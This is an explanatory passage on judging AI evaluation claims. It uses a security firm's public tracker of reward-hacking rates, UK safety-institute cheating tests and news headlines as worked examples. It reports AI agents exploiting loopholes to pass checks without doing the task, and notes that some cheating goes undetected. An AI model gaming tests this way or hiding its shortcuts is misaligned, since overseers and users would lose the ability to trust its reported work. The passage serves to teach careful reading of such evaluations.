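The Network says evaluators should always grade the models' answers in the same way, but they don't always have to give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. When the comparator is an older model, evaluators should put similar effort into prompting both. An evaluator who spends two weeks refining prompts for the new model and runs the old one on its default settings has done much the same as a drug company that gives the rival drug at the wrong dose. The Network also tells evaluators to refine prompts on different questions from the ones they use for the final score, because otherwise the new model's prompts may be tailored to the test.

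*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers the trials that the Network leaves out. It recommends that researchers name the comparison condition in the title of their paper and justify their choice of comparator, whether that is no tool, a different tool, standard practice or a placebo interface (the same screen with the AI features turned off). They should also disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

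These guidelines are demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. For new claims about AI's effects, they replace the usual 5% significance level with 0.5%. A trial would then need about 93 people per group, instead of 55, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50%. In a laboratory trial, the extra people could cost as much as a second control group, which might be more informative.

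### Checking a published score

Someone who reads a score in a report or news story can't redo the evaluation, but can usually look for five things.

| What to look for | What its absence can hide |
|---|---|
| Both raw rates, with the numbers behind them | A large ratio between two tiny rates |
| The tools, time and effort on each side | Experts in a hurry, or an older model on default settings |
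| Who chose the comparator, and when | A choice that suits the evaluator, made after seeing the results |
| The comparator's date | Progress that has nothing to do with the new system |
| The strongest available alternative | A win over something nobody would use |

The Frontier Hazard Tracker is a good case to try them on. Gray Swan, the security firm whose attack tests appeared earlier, launched this public ranking in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures "reward hacking", meaning that an AI agent exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these results:

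| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker reports the raw rates, which come from 25 scenarios. If every scenario counts equally, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single loophole could therefore explain the whole gap between OpenAI's best model and Anthropic's, but not the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%. The tracker is much better evidence that Grok 4.7 cheats more than Claude than it is of which company ranks first.

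On who chose the comparators, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But Gray Swan has ties to companies it ranks. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, and Anthropic uses its automated attacker. There is no sign that the partnership helped Nvidia, whose open models were among the worst for cheating and included the model most vulnerable to prompt injection, at 94.3%.

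The models are recent but aren't all the same kind of product, so a reader can't judge Google as a whole from one model on one test. Gemini 3.8 Flash has the worst cheating rate in the table, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the best results on prompt injection, at 2.3% and 2.5%.

The rates also depend on the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate set of tasks, produced rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models exploit some loopholes more often than others, so these rates don't show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero is more honest than Grok 4.7.

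Any such rate also leaves out cheating that the evaluators miss. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its figures on cheating by AI agents show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A model whose cheating is hard to detect could even rank above one that cheats less but is easier to catch.

### What the ranking leaves open

Gray Swan compares models with each other, so its tracker shows which ones cheat more. A company deciding whether to use a model also needs to know how much cheating it can tolerate. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says the rate should be "very close to 0%", because agents encounter similar opportunities to cheat many times a day.

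The arithmetic supports the concern. If an agent meets 20 such opportunities a day, a 0.8% rate means cheating about once every six days, and a 62.8% rate means more than 12 times a day. But the harm depends on what happens next:

undetected cheating = opportunities × cheating rate × share that checks miss

Suppose one company uses a model with a 0.8% cheating rate and never checks the model's work. Another uses a model with a 4.1% rate, and its checks catch 90% of the cheating. At the second company, about 0.4% of opportunities lead to undetected cheating, about half the rate at the first. The tracker can help a company choose a model, but the tolerable rate depends on how the company checks the work and how much harm a missed shortcut would do.

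The ranking doesn't show how people would behave either. To find out, Gray Swan could give freelancers the same 25 jobs with the same loopholes, and pay them for passing the same checks. If 10% took the shortcut, the best models would be more honest than the freelancers in this setting, but if only 0.5% did, every model in the table would be less honest. That comparison would matter to an employer replacing freelancers with agents. It wouldn't establish what rate is safe, since one model may do the work of thousands of people and repeat the same shortcut each time.

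### Rewriting a headline

TechRadar wrote in its headline on the tracker that "OpenAI and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat", but didn't specify less likely than what. The word "newest" suggests a comparison with the same companies' older models, as do the article's reference to a "reduced frequency" of cheating and its question about whether this is the end of reward hacking.

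The figures behind the story compare different companies' models on one set of tests. To show a reduction, Gray Swan would have to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's earlier models on the same scenarios as the new ones, and TechRadar gives no such comparison.

"Far less likely" is also open to question. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, so their strongest rival is the model in eighth, whose rate TechRadar and iAfrica don't give. Comparing 0.8% with the 62.8% at the bottom would make the lead look enormous but repeat the mistake of choosing the weakest comparator.

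A more accurate headline would be "OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated less often than rival companies' models in 25 test scenarios". The first paragraph could give the rates, 0.8% and 4.1%, and the range among rivals.

Some headlines have no comparator because they only report that something happened. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* is about cybersecurity tests that the UK government's AI Security Institute ran on five models. The Institute says it measured *attempted* cheating, so The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* is closer to the source.

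Neither headline gives a rate, and with many runs, "every" can be true even when cheating is rare. If five models each had a 1% chance of cheating in each run, and each had 300 runs, the chance that all five cheated at least once would be about 78%. The same headline would also be true if all five cheated in every run.
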